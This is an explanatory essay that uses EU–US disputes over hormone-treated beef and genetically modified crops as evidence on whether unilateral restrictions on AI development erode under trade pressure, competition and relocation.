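# EU–US divergence over food and chemicals as evidence on restricting AI unilaterally

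## The claim that unilateral restraint erodes, and how to test it

Since the 1980s the European Union (EU) has restricted growth hormones in beef, genetically modified crops, some food additives and many industrial chemicals, while American firms have kept making and using most of them. The two economies trade heavily, and American governments have contested several of the EU's rules for decades. This history is a long record of unilateral restraint, in which one jurisdiction or firm restricts a technology that its competitors remain free to use.

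Many people in AI policy, including some who think the technology very dangerous, hold that a country or company that restricts AI alone will gain little, because trade pressure and competition will wear the restriction down or the work will carry on somewhere else. For AI, this is still mostly a forecast. The EU's AI Act dates only from 2024, and EU legislators amended it in 2026. Rules on food and chemicals have been in place for up to four decades, so there has been more time to see whether they erode.

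A unilateral restriction can fail in two ways, which arguments about AI often conflate. It may not last, or it may last but not achieve its purpose because the hazard continues at the same scale in other countries. A restriction can also be useful for some years and then lapse.

### The claim as people make it about AI

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, put the claim in about its strongest form in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, calling the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that powerful systems emerge from a simple combination of enough data and computation, so if one company declines to build them, others will do so "nearly as fast". If every company in the democratic world stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian states would keep going, because the economic and military prize is so large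 and nobody can enforce a halt. On this view, even a coalition much bigger than the EU would be too small. The one opening he saw was to deny autocracies advanced chips for a few years, which would give democracies a lead they could use to build more carefully.

Anthropic applied similar reasoning to itself a month later. The company had adopted a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks in September 2023. The original version included a promise to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI. In the third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and declines to commit to the latter alone. If one developer paused while others pressed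 on, the company argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The head of Google DeepMind had raised a similar concern, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

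The episode is a small case of erosion, the weakening of a restriction over time by repeal, exemption, delay or lack of enforcement. The promise lasted about two years and five months. Anthropic gave it up before the situation it feared had occurred, writing that the situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. A restriction can apparently erode when people only expect competitive pressure, so someone looking for the moment when the pressure arrived would miss the erosion.

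Anthropic's position shifted somewhat during 2026. In June, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic still argued that a pause by a single lab would change little except who leads the field, and that a credible slowdown needed several leading labs in several countries, each able to verify that the others had stopped. By September, Amodei (2026) was calling for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that Anthropic could give outside evaluators employee-like access on its own, but that limits on the rate of progress needed coordination among companies in democracies, and anything wider needed talks with authoritarian governments. In November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", but he also announced new unilateral steps, including a training delay of at least six weeks, which Lotz (2026)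 reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shares the worry about competitors but would still have developers pause research as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says the aim is to buy time, signal seriousness to China, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as the race allowed. Lifland does not dispute that a lone pause is unstable over many years, but he thinks it is worth having as a first step. His group also estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, so a firm may well keep its restriction in full and still change very little.

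Governments make the claim too. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. PBS's *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit* (2025) described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts. Vance speaks for a government whose firms would bear the cost of complying with foreign rules, and Amodei runs a company that competes in the market he describes. These interests don't make the claim wrong, but they are a reason to want evidence from outside the industry.

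Together, these statements imply not only that rules cost money but also that a restriction gives an advantage to anyone who doesn't adopt it. They also imply that this advantage grows with the value of the technology, so the restrictions that matter most should be the hardest to keep.

### Retaliation, competitiveness and relocation

The claim rests on three separate mechanisms, which need separate evidence.

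Foreign governments can punish the restriction. Under trade law, the World Trade Organization (WTO) may authorise a member to retaliate, which means imposing extra tariffs on another member that does not comply with a ruling. Governments also threaten tariffs without a ruling. Vance told the Paris summit that other countries were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that "America cannot and will not accept that" (Euronews, 2025). In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. A day later President Trump announced a trade investigation of the EU (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

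Such threats can fall on industries outside the dispute. *Trump Threatens the EU with Huge Retaliatory Tariffs* (Feng, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes the trade analyst Yan Guangpu, who expects the damage to fall largely on European exporters with no connection to technology. France has taxed the revenue of large digital companies at 3% since 2019, and in June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine in response. The threat is supposed to give winegrowers who had no view on digital taxes a reason to lobby against one. Whether the EU gives way then depends on how much political influence those exporters have at home, compared with the people who want the rule.

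Loss of competitiveness erodes a rule through pressure from domestic producers, who bear its cost while foreign rivals do not. They lose sales, or say they will, and press their own government for relief. Asking for outright repeal is conspicuous, so relief is more likely to come as exemptions, longer deadlines and light enforcement.

Relocation can undermine a restriction even if the law stays in place. Production moves to a country without the restriction, and the goods may come back as imports, while the law's supporters can point to a fall in the activity at home. Retaliation and lost competitiveness mainly threaten a restriction's survival, while relocation mainly threatens its effectiveness. Relocation can also affect survival, because an industry that has left no longer lobbies for repeal, and one that can credibly threaten to leave lobbies harder.

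### Technologies that states did hold back

The historical case against the claim comes from *Paths Untaken* (2022), in which the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected technologies that states or firms delayed, abandoned or never built, although many people at the time thought they were inevitable. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. Edward Teller's planned 10-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military's research agency, ended a ten-year effort to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing.

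The reasons varied. In some cases officials thought the technology would not work or would cost too much. In others the cause was bureaucratic infighting or political instability, and in a few Maas finds real concern about risk, treaty commitments or public opinion. He also argues that people systematically undercount such cases, partly because histories give much less attention to weapons that were never built. And once a state has abandoned a technology, later observers tend to assume that it was never viable and that the state would have raced to build it if it had been.

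Maas's examples are a good reason not to treat the erosion claim as obvious, but they are weaker evidence that it is false. Many are weapons or state projects, with one institution in charge and no customers waiting, and in several the main rivals gave up the same thing. These cases differ considerably from one jurisdiction forgoing a profitable product while its competitors sell it. Maas concedes much of this. He writes that past unilateral restraint seems to have been easier where development was long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, where a single institution owned the technology, or where the public disliked it, and he judges these features absent or weaker for AI.

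Food and chemicals fill part of the gap. Hormones, seeds, dyes and pesticides are ordinary commercial goods that many private firms make and that earn money straight away. The United States kept using them while the EU restricted them, and it had the means and motive to object to the restrictions. But these well-known disputes may not be typical of restrictions in general, since a rule that was quietly dropped would leave less of a record.

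### What to look for in each case

For each restriction there are four things to check.

1. Is the rule still in force? This is the easiest to establish, and on its own it says little about what the rule does.
2. What exemptions, delays or gaps in enforcement has it acquired? A ban with a broad exemption can be weaker than a limit that inspectors enforce.
3. How much of the activity leaked to other countries or returned through imports?
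4. Did other governments or firms copy the rule? Copying shrinks the advantage of staying out and leaves fewer places for the activity to go.

Leakage is the one of these that has a standard measure. Economists developed it for climate policy, where a carbon price in one country can push factories into another:

leakage rate = increase in the activity abroad ÷ reduction at home

If a restriction cuts an activity by 100 units at home and output abroad rises by 60 units as a result, the leakage rate is 60% and the activity falls by 40 units worldwide. At a leakage rate of 100%, the restriction only moves the activity abroad, and above 100% it increases the worldwide total.

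Leakage is usually hard to measure because only the increase in foreign output that the restriction caused should count. If foreign output would have grown by 50 units anyway, 10 of the 60 units are leakage and the rate is 10%. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule, so any figure depends on a guess, and nobody has published a figure for most food and chemical rules. Often the best available evidence is a trade flow or a change in acreage that shows the direction of the effect.

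Units may also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a restriction cuts 100 units at home and 60% of them leak abroad, where each unit does twice as much harm. The 60 extra units abroad do as much harm as 120 at home, so the restriction increases total harm by the equivalent of 20 domestic units. If activity abroad is *k* times as harmful, the restriction reduces harm only when the leakage rate is below 1/*k*. Anthropic's case against pausing alone follows the same reasoning, since the company fears that less careful developers would take the lead and that even partial leakage could therefore leave the world less safe.

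Whether leakage defeats a restriction also depends on where the harm falls, so the same leakage rate can be harmless for one restriction and defeat the purpose of another. A ban on making a product at home still allows imports. A ban on selling it stops imports too, but foreign producers can still supply other countries. A sales ban can therefore fully protect Europeans from a residue in their food even while production abroad booms. But if the hazard crosses borders, production abroad is most of the problem.

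### When other countries follow

A jurisdiction's rules can also spread to other countries. Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, named this the Brussels effect, in which firms follow EU rules worldwide (de facto) or other governments copy them into law (de jure). Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect* distinguishes it from treaties, which need agreement, and from coercion, which needs sanctions, because it works through the market. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that markets, other states and international institutions can do little to constrain the EU's regulatory power, which is nearly the opposite of the erosion claim.

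Her theory has five conditions. The regulator must govern a market large enough that leaving it costs a firm more than complying. It needs regulatory capacity (the expertise to write detailed rules and the power to punish those who break them). It must choose strict standards, since a firm that meets the strictest rule usually meets the others as well. The rule must apply to something that cannot easily move, such as consumers. A company that wants to sell to Europeans has to accept European rules, whereas capital can go to another financial centre. Finally, the product must be indivisible, meaning that it is cheaper for the firm to make one version for everyone than separate versions for the EU and elsewhere.

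The last condition, which concerns whether a firm can divide production between markets, probably does the most to distinguish one case from another. Suppose a firm sells a million units a year outside the EU and could run a separate European production line for €5 million a year. If compliance adds €2 to each unit, selling the EU version worldwide costs an extra €2 million, which is less than the cost of a separate line, so the firm will do it. If compliance adds €10, the extra cost is €10 million, and the firm will split its production. American consumers then see no change, and the firm still has a reason to fight the rule in Brussels.

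*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applies much the same list to AI, but considers the cost of differentiating products instead of treating divisibility as a yes-or-no question. Amodei's November essay describes a similar effect between companies. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the firms they turned down, and he reports that those firms then nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible because rivals do not want to lose recruits, just as exporters do not want to lose a market.

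The Brussels effect and erosion can occur together, or neither may occur. A firm may adopt the EU standard worldwide while lobbying against it. A rule that nobody copies may last for decades, as long as its supporters at home are willing to pay for it.

### How the EU and the US decide, and what the WTO can do

EU law contains a general precautionary principle, which lets the authorities act against a risk before it is fully proven. The EU treaties make it a basis of environmental policy, and the general food law of 2002 applies it to food. If an assessment finds a possible harm and the science remains uncertain, the EU may adopt provisional measures, which must be proportionate and reviewed within a reasonable time. Scientific bodies such as the European Food Safety Authority assess the risk. Politicians and officials then decide how to respond and may weigh social and economic factors that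 the scientists did not.

The United States has no single principle of this kind. Congress sets the test product by product, and agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency apply it. To restrict something already on sale, an agency must usually have evidence of harm that will hold up in court, and under some statutes it must also weigh the costs. The contrast with the EU is one of degree, because American law also requires advance approval for new drugs and pesticides, and federal rules ban interstate sales of raw milk for drinking, while several European countries allow raw milk to be sold.

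The EU and the US are both members of the WTO, whose main agreement on food is the SPS Agreement of 1995, which covers food safety and animal and plant health. Each member may choose its own level of protection, but its measures must rest on a risk assessment unless they follow international standards. Where the evidence is insufficient, a member may act provisionally, but it must seek better evidence and review the measure. These rules allow some precaution, but less than EU law does. The agreement does not cover rules on AI systems, though other WTO agreements, on technical regulations and on services, may.

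A WTO dispute begins with consultations. If these fail after 60 days, the complaining member can ask for a panel, whose report either side may appeal. Members then adopt the result almost automatically, because blocking it would take a consensus that includes the winner. The loser normally has up to 15 months to comply. If it misses that deadline, the winner can negotiate compensation or seek authority to retaliate with extra tariffs, which arbitrators limit to the value of the trade it has lost. The procedure has been less dependable since December 2019, when the United States' blocking of new appointments left the Appellate Body without the quorum it needs to hear cases.

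The WTO cannot repeal a member's law, fine the member or award damages for past losses. If a member keeps a rule after losing a case, the WTO can authorize the complaining country to retaliate against its trade, up to a set limit. A rich member can decide to accept this, as the EU did after it lost the case over hormone-treated beef. Threats made outside the WTO have no such limit. The investigation that Trump announced in July 2026 rests on Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which lets Washington decide for itself whether a foreign policy burdens American commerce and how high the tariffs should be.

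## Hormone-treated beef

American cattle producers have used growth hormones since the 1950s. The hormones, usually released slowly from an implant in the ear, make cattle grow faster on less feed and produce leaner meat. About two-thirds of American cattle receive them, and in large feedlots nearly all do, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (January 2017). The dispute with Europe concerns six substances: three that occur naturally in cattle (oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone) and three that are synthetic (zeranol, trenbolone acetate and melengestrol acetate).

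### From a veal scandal to an import ban

European suspicion of these drugs goes back to the 1970s. French veal producers were illegally using diethylstilboestrol, a synthetic oestrogen that the United States also bans in cattle, and consumers linked it to reports of hormonal irregularities in Italian adolescents. Between 1981 and 1988, the European Community, the EU's forerunner, issued a series of directives that confined natural hormones to veterinary treatment, banned synthetic ones and closed its market to meat from treated animals.

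The United States objected under the trade rules of the time, and in late 1987 President Reagan announced 100% tariffs on about $100 million of European goods, then suspended them. Under this pressure, the Community delayed full application of the import ban until 1 January 1989. When the ban took effect, the United States imposed 100% tariffs on goods worth $93 million a year, close to the roughly $100 million in annual beef exports it estimated it had lost. The tariffs lasted until May 1996, but the Community kept the ban.

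By then the WTO existed, and its SPS Agreement gave the United States a specific rule to invoke. The United States (DS26) and Canada (DS48) each brought a complaint in 1996.

### Why the EU lost

In *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1997), a WTO panel found that the EU had not based its ban on international standards or on a risk assessment, and that its stricter treatment of hormones than of comparable drugs was a disguised restriction on trade. In January 1998 the Appellate Body reversed the findings on international standards and disguised restriction, and the European Commission welcomed the outcome. But the EU still lost the case because it had not based the ban on a risk assessment.

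The WTO Appellate Body read this requirement fairly generously. A government does not have to quantify the risk or show that it exceeds some minimum. It can use an assessment made by another country or an international organisation, and it can side with a minority of qualified scientists. But it must have an assessment, and the results must "reasonably support" the measure.

None of the EU's evidence both examined hormone residues in meat from treated cattle and found that they posed a risk. Several reports had looked at these residues and concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. Other material, including monographs from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, indicated that the hormones could in general cause cancer but did not examine the small amounts left in meat. There was almost no evidence on melengestrol, partly because the United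 States and Canada declined to submit assessments that they regarded as confidential.

One scientist at the hearings, Dr Lucier, said that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and estimated that one of those cases would come from eating meat from cattle treated as prescribed. The Appellate Body noted that, at a rate of one in a million, up to 371 of the EU's 371 million people might be affected. Lucier was speaking only of women, so about half that number would be closer to his estimate. But he had not studied residues in meat himself, and the Appellate Body would not let a single opinion outweigh the studies that had examined them.

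The EU also argued that even if hormones are safe when used correctly, some farmers will misuse them and inspectors may not notice. The panel had refused to consider this because it saw misuse as a matter of policy, not science. The Appellate Body disagreed, writing that a risk assessment may cover harm in "the real world where people live and work and die". But the EU had never assessed the risk of misuse. The closest it had was a 1995 conference paper with a theoretical framework for studying the problem.

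The EU also invoked the precautionary principle, but the Appellate Body held that the principle could not override the explicit duty to have a risk assessment.

### Protection for European farmers

American ranchers have long argued that the ban is a disguised trade barrier, and there is some evidence for this. In the 1980s, European farm subsidies had built up large and costly beef surpluses. The Congressional Research Service found that many European cattle producers backed the import ban partly because they feared cheaper American meat. The WTO panel also noted that the EU still allowed farmers to feed piglets carbadox, a growth promoter and known carcinogen. The EU had no surplus of pork and was more concerned with selling it competitively abroad.

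The Appellate Body agreed that the EU could not justify treating carbadox so much more leniently than the hormones. It did not accept that this proved protectionism, because the ban applied to European farmers as well as American ones. The record also showed real public anxiety, made worse by scandals over smuggled veterinary drugs. The EU also needed a common rule to create a single market in beef, since four or five member states had allowed some hormones while the rest prohibited them.

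Both motives were probably at work, and the combination helped the ban last. Because the ban also covered imports, European farmers did not have to compete with cheaper hormone-treated beef at home, though they still did in export markets. As a result, farmers who might otherwise have lobbied against the ban joined consumer groups in pressing for it.

### The price of holding out

The EU had until 13 May 1999 to comply, but it had not finished its scientific review by then and kept the ban. The United States asked to retaliate against $202 million of trade a year, and WTO arbitrators allowed $116.8 million. The US trade representative's summary, *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, describes that figure as the estimated annual harm to American exports. The arbitrators allowed Canada C$11.3 million, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*.

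From 29 July 1999, the United States charged a 100% duty on a list of products that included Roquefort, truffles, goose pâté, mustard, chocolate and tinned tomatoes. It exempted British goods because Britain had supported lifting the ban.

EU exporters sold roughly $195 billion of goods to the United States in 1999, and the sanctions covered about 0.06% of that trade. US imports of the listed goods fell from $129.5 million in 1998 to $15.5 million in 2000 and stayed near that level. The lost sales came to about $115 million a year, or some 30 cents per EU resident. This probably overstates the loss, because exporters could sell some of the goods elsewhere and because sales in 1998 were well above the $87.3 million recorded in 1996.

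The loss was very uneven, as the Congressional Research Service's figures for American imports show (in millions of dollars).

| Product | 1998 | 2000 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit juice | 25.4 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Processed tomatoes | 21.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Meat products | 20.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Mustard | 5.3 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Cheese | 4.4 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| All listed goods | 129.5 | 15.5 | 14.5 |

American buyers could easily get tomatoes from someone else. Many of those who wanted Roquefort or Dijon mustard paid the duty.

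Some of the farmers who supplied milk for Roquefort directed their anger over the duties at the United States rather than at the ban, and in August 1999 a group led by José Bové wrecked a half-built McDonald's in the French town of Millau. American importers also objected. Gilda Industries, which imported toasted bread from Spain, sued the US government to get its product off the list of goods subject to the duties.

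The EU could hold out for so long partly because the sanctions cost it little. The arbitrators' limit was low, since the United States had never sold Europe much beef. The case is therefore weak evidence about how the EU would respond to costly sanctions. If trade had held steady, the duties on the hormone list would have come to $116.8 million, less than one hundredth of the $19.5 billion that a 10% tariff on everything the EU sold to the United States in 1999 would have cost.

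### New studies and the 2003 amendment

After losing the case, the EU commissioned 17 studies on the hormones, and a scientific committee reviewed the evidence in 1999, 2000 and 2002. The committee concluded that oestradiol-17β should count as a carcinogen and that nobody could set a safe threshold for any of the six hormones. In September 2003 the EU amended its law to ban oestradiol permanently and the other five provisionally while it looked for better data. Farmers still could not use any of the six to fatten cattle, but the EU changed its legal argument. It now relied on the SPS Agreement's allowance for provisional measures and said that it had complied with the ruling.

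American officials replied that the studies contained little new and did not amount to a risk assessment. They considered implant residues physiologically insignificant for people who eat the meat. They could cite reviews by a joint expert committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, by British advisers in 1999 and 2006, and by Australian regulators in 2003. Codex, the international body that sets food standards, had decided in 1995 that the three natural hormones needed no residue limits when used properly. The WTO panel had observed that some ordinary foods such as eggs and broccoli contain more natural hormone than treated meat does.

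A scientific conference that the EU itself held in 1995 found no evidence of a health risk from the natural hormones, although it also called limits on their use "a reasonable safeguard of public health".

European scientists gave more weight to gaps in the evidence. They argued that there were too few data on residues to calculate people's exposure, and that some groups, especially children before puberty, might be unusually sensitive. In 2007 the European Food Safety Authority reviewed the newer research and found convincing evidence that people who eat more red meat have higher rates of certain hormone-dependent cancers. But it said that whether hormone residues contribute to this "is currently unknown", and it saw no reason to revise the earlier opinions.

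The two sides disagree mainly about what to do when a substance can cause cancer and people eat very little of it. American regulators think long use and reassuring studies are enough to permit it. The EU wants a demonstrated safe dose, which its scientists say they cannot establish from the data. Most of the reviews support the American position on hormones that farmers use as directed, while the European case looks stronger on misuse. Without conclusive testing, it is unclear whether the ban has prevented any illness. It has reduced Europeans' exposure to added hormones, but that is less than the protection from cancer its supporters wanted.

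### The 2008 ruling

In November 2004 the EU brought its own case, DS320, arguing that the United States should have dropped its sanctions once the EU had changed the ban. The panel ruled in March 2008 that the EU's science still did not justify the ban, but that the United States and Canada had been wrong to decide for themselves that the EU had not complied.

In October 2008 the Appellate Body reversed both sets of findings. It could not complete the analysis, according to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations database on environmental law, so it made no finding on whether the 2003 ban was lawful. The original rulings against the EU therefore stayed in effect. The Congressional Research Service says the Appellate Body found the ban compatible with WTO law, which seems too strong.

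Each side presented the result as support for its position. An American statement in Drovers' *WTO vindicates sanctions in the EU-hormone dispute* said the report "validates the additional duties". In its statement in The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat*, the European side looked forward "confidently" to the next steps and stressed the scientific basis of the 2003 law. After 12 years of litigation, both the EU's ban and the US tariffs were still in place.

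### A quota in place of sanctions

In 1999 the EU suggested resolving the dispute through compensation, a labelling scheme in place of the ban, or a temporary ban. The United States, supported by most of its beef industry, insisted on full removal of the ban, but settled for compensation ten years later.

In January 2009 the outgoing Bush administration announced a new retaliation list that covered more EU countries and raised the duty on Roquefort to 300%. The Obama administration postponed it, and on 13 May 2009 the two sides signed a memorandum of understanding. The EU opened a duty-free quota of 20,000 tonnes a year for beef from cattle that had never received growth hormones, in addition to an existing quota of 11,500 tonnes at a 20% tariff. In return, the United States dropped the new list and cut back the old one.

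The duty-free quota rose to 45,000 tonnes in August 2012. The US had already lifted the remaining tariffs in May 2011, earlier than the deal required, while the EU ban stayed in place. The trade press attributed the early removal to an October 2010 US court ruling in the case Gilda had brought. The ruling made it possible for importers to claim refunds.

The EU made a real concession but kept the ban. European farmers faced more competition from imported beef, all of which had to meet the same standard as theirs. European imports of American beef averaged $5–6 million a year between 2000 and 2006, and by 2015 imports of fresh and chilled beef alone had reached nearly $260 million. That is more than twice what the arbitrators thought the United States was losing because of the ban, before adjusting for inflation. The American beef industry says it would sell far more without the ban.

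Other countries could use the quota too, which was a flaw from the American point of view. The quota covered beef from young cattle that had spent at least their last 100 days on a grain-rich diet. That described American feedlot beef fairly well, but producers in Australia, Uruguay and Argentina learned to meet the definition and filled most of the quota. The United States shipped 17,000 to 18,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2015, about 40% of the quota. In December 2016 the US trade representative took the first steps towards bringing the tariffs back.

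In 2019 the EU addressed this complaint by agreeing to reserve 35,000 of the 45,000 tonnes for the United States, phased in over seven years, with the rest open to all other exporters. The total volume and the safety standards stayed the same, according to the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament. The other exporting countries therefore bore most of the loss from this second concession.

### Separate herds

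American exporters could use the quota only because they could keep untreated cattle separate from treated ones. The US Department of Agriculture has run a certification programme, the Non-Hormone Treated Cattle Program, since 1989. Cattle must come from approved farms and feedlots, be individually identified, and have a signed affidavit that they have never received hormonal growth promoters. The slaughterhouse keeps the animals and their meat separate from others, and independent laboratories test tissue samples. Third parties verify each stage from birth to slaughter, auditors visit every year, and each shipment needs a health certificate.

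At first few plants took part and the beef was expensive to raise and ship, so exports fell well short of even the old quota. American shipments of supposedly untreated beef sometimes contained hormones that the EU bans, which held up negotiations. Larger plants joined later, and shipments rose from about 4,900 tonnes in 2008 to 16,500 in 2010, once the duty-free quota had made separation worthwhile. By the end of 2016 the department had approved more than a dozen farms, feedlots and cattle management groups.

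Beef is a highly divisible product because a rancher can raise one herd without hormones for Europe and treat another. The EU ban therefore had no de facto Brussels effect, and American feedlots went on using the drugs. It had little de jure effect either. Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Mexico, Chile, South Africa and Japan all allow growth hormones in beef production, and outside the EU the ban has spread mainly to European countries that follow the EU's single-market rules. This limited reach hardly mattered, since the ban was meant only to protect people who eat beef in Europe. Divisibility probably made a settlement easier, because the American industry could supply Europe without changing how it raised the rest of its cattle.

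### Enforcement in Brazil

A ban of this kind depends on what happens on farms abroad. *EU groups raise concerns after Brazil audit findings* (Food Safety News, 2024) reported that EU inspectors in May and June 2024 found gaps in Brazil's ability to trace the use of oestradiol in cattle bound for Europe. The only assurance that the beef was hormone-free came from sworn statements that the Brazilian authorities could not verify. Brazil promised a new system of controls and said it would export no beef from female cattle until the system was in place. Brazilian farmers do not give oestradiol to males, which suggests that they use it for breeding rather than fattening, but EU law bars the meat for both uses.

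Two auditors returned to Brazil in October 2025 and found that some farmers could not produce prescriptions for the hormones they had used, and that beef from treated animals had gone to the EU, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *Broken promises*. Brazil had to strike off an entire inspection body for overlooking breaches on farms. The Irish Farmers Journal's *Brazilian hormone beef recall leaves Brussels a laughing stock* reported that the beef had reached ten European countries through Rotterdam and that people had eaten some of it before the recall. The Commission imposed no sanctions on the exporters, saying that it was up to Brazil to fix the problems.

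The Irish Farmers Journal's readers compete with Brazilian beef, and its headlines reflect that, but the main findings come from the Commission's auditors. According to their report (European Commission, 2026), Brazil had approved only 1,234 of its roughly 2.5 million cattle farms to supply the EU, less than 0.05%, and the controls failed even on this small group. A senior Commission official argued in the Journal's *Brussels hopes boots on the ground can stop Brazilian hormone beef imports* that the discovery "at least partially shows that the system works", and promised more inspectors. This is partly right, since nobody would have recalled the beef without an audit. But auditors visit only occasionally, and nobody knows how much treated beef arrived before they looked.

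The EU has kept the ban itself intact, including through the 2025 tariff talks with Washington, and the US trade representative still lists the WTO case as pending. On 3 September 2026 the EU suspended all imports of Brazilian meat, but over antibiotics, not hormones, according to ABC News' *European Union halts imports of Brazilian goods including beef* (2026). In May it had removed Brazil from its list of countries that comply with its antibiotic rules, The Brussels Times' *EU decides to suspend imports of Brazilian meat from Thursday* (2026) reported. An audit of poultry and honey was already under way when the suspension began. Brazil had not yet given the guarantees the EU needed to start one for beef, according to Euronews' *EU suspension of Brazilian meat comes into force, despite negociations* (2026). A Commission spokesperson said in Lusa's *Brazil* (2026) that these guarantees must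 cover the animal's entire life, which is much longer for cattle than for chickens.

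## Genetically modified crops

Scientists make a genetically modified organism (GMO) by altering its genes in ways that ordinary breeding cannot. Most GM crops survive a weedkiller, produce an insecticide, or do both. Farmers can spray the weedkiller over a whole field of resistant crops, such as Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybeans, without killing them. Crops known as Bt crops produce an insecticide that comes from a soil bacterium. American farmers began planting both types on a large scale in 1996. By the end of 1998 the EU had stopped approving new GM crops.

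The EU bans growth hormones both on European farms and in imported beef, but it restricts growing GM crops more than importing them. European farmers plant almost no GM crops, while their livestock eat millions of tonnes of imported GM soy. The EU has restricted growing for more than 25 years, but it halted new import approvals for less than six.

### How Europe turned against GM crops

Bernauer (2003), in *Genes, Trade, and Regulation*, dates the split between Europe and the United States to the end of the 1980s. American regulators decided to judge the finished product, so a GM tomato that was as safe as any other needed no special law or label. The EU chose to regulate the process, and its 1990 directive required a company to get permission before testing any GM plant outdoors and again before selling it.

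The EU was still fairly open to GM products at this stage. It had licensed 18 by 1998, nine of them crops, according to *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper written for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop in about 2001. Most European governments expected the technology to make their farms more competitive, and France was among the most enthusiastic.

In March 1996 the British government announced that ten people had developed a fatal brain disease, probably because of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Ministers had insisted for years that British beef was safe, and the European Commission had believed them. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it left many Europeans unwilling to believe officials who called a food safe.

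The first American GM soybeans arrived a few months later. They made up about 2% of that year's harvest, but exporters had mixed them with the rest without labelling them. The EU had approved these beans, so the shipments were legal. European food retailers still demanded separate supplies, and Unilever's German division cancelled an order for 650,000 tonnes unless the seller could guarantee that none of the beans were GM.

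Between 1996 and 1998, the share of Britons strongly opposed to GM food rose from 29% to 40%. Monsanto spent $1.6 million on advertisements in Britain and France in 1998 to improve its image, but the share of British consumers with a negative opinion of GM products rose from 44% before the campaign to 51% after it. Iceland, a British frozen food chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, removed GM soy from its own products, and Sainsbury's and other supermarkets followed. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their book on the dispute, Murphy and Levidow write that politicians imposed a moratorium to try to regain control only after protesters and retailers had acted.

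Some national governments had already begun to ban GM crops that the EU had approved. The 1990 directive let a government provisionally ban an approved product if it had good reason to think the product dangerous. Between 1997 and 2001, Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg all used this clause against GM maize or oilseed rape (Young 2011, *Of Executive Preferences and Societal Constraints*).

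The EU approved its last GM foods in April 1998 and its last live GM plants, two carnations, that October, according to a Reuters chronology in GMWatch's *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004). In June 1999, environment ministers from 12 of the 15 member states made the halt explicit in two declarations, held by the Danish parliament as *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999). Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would have new authorisations suspended until the EU adopted rules on labelling and traceability. Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden said they would authorise no GMO for sale until someone had shown that it did no harm to health or the environment. Taken literally, the second position was stricter, because nobody can prove that a product does no harm at all.

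Protectionism explains less here than for beef. Europe grew very little soy and was roughly self-sufficient in maize, so its farmers had few sales to protect. Its livestock farmers stood to pay more for feed. France's main farmers' union had supported Bt maize. Several leading GM seed developers, including Novartis, Zeneca and Rhône-Poulenc, were European and lost their home market.

*The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* attributes the change to a new European approach to risk in general. It argues that American health and environmental rules tended to be stricter until the mid-1980s, and that European rules have often been stricter since. *Transatlantic patterns of risk regulation* (2017), published by the risk research body IRGC, disputes this. It cites work on a random sample of rules in which European precaution had risen by less than 6% relative to American precaution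 since 1990, and warns that people generalise from a few famous examples, including hormones and GM food. The random sample is better evidence about the overall pattern, and it suggests that the particular events of 1996–1999 mattered more for GM crops than any general European caution.

### How a minority could hold up approvals

In 1999 the EU member states had 87 votes in total, and approving a new GM plant required 62, according to BioWorld, a biotechnology news service. Any group with 26 votes could therefore block an approval. The five governments that declared the suspension had 30 votes, with ten each from France and Italy, five from Greece, three from Denmark and two from Luxembourg. Belgium and Austria later joined them, bringing the total to 39.

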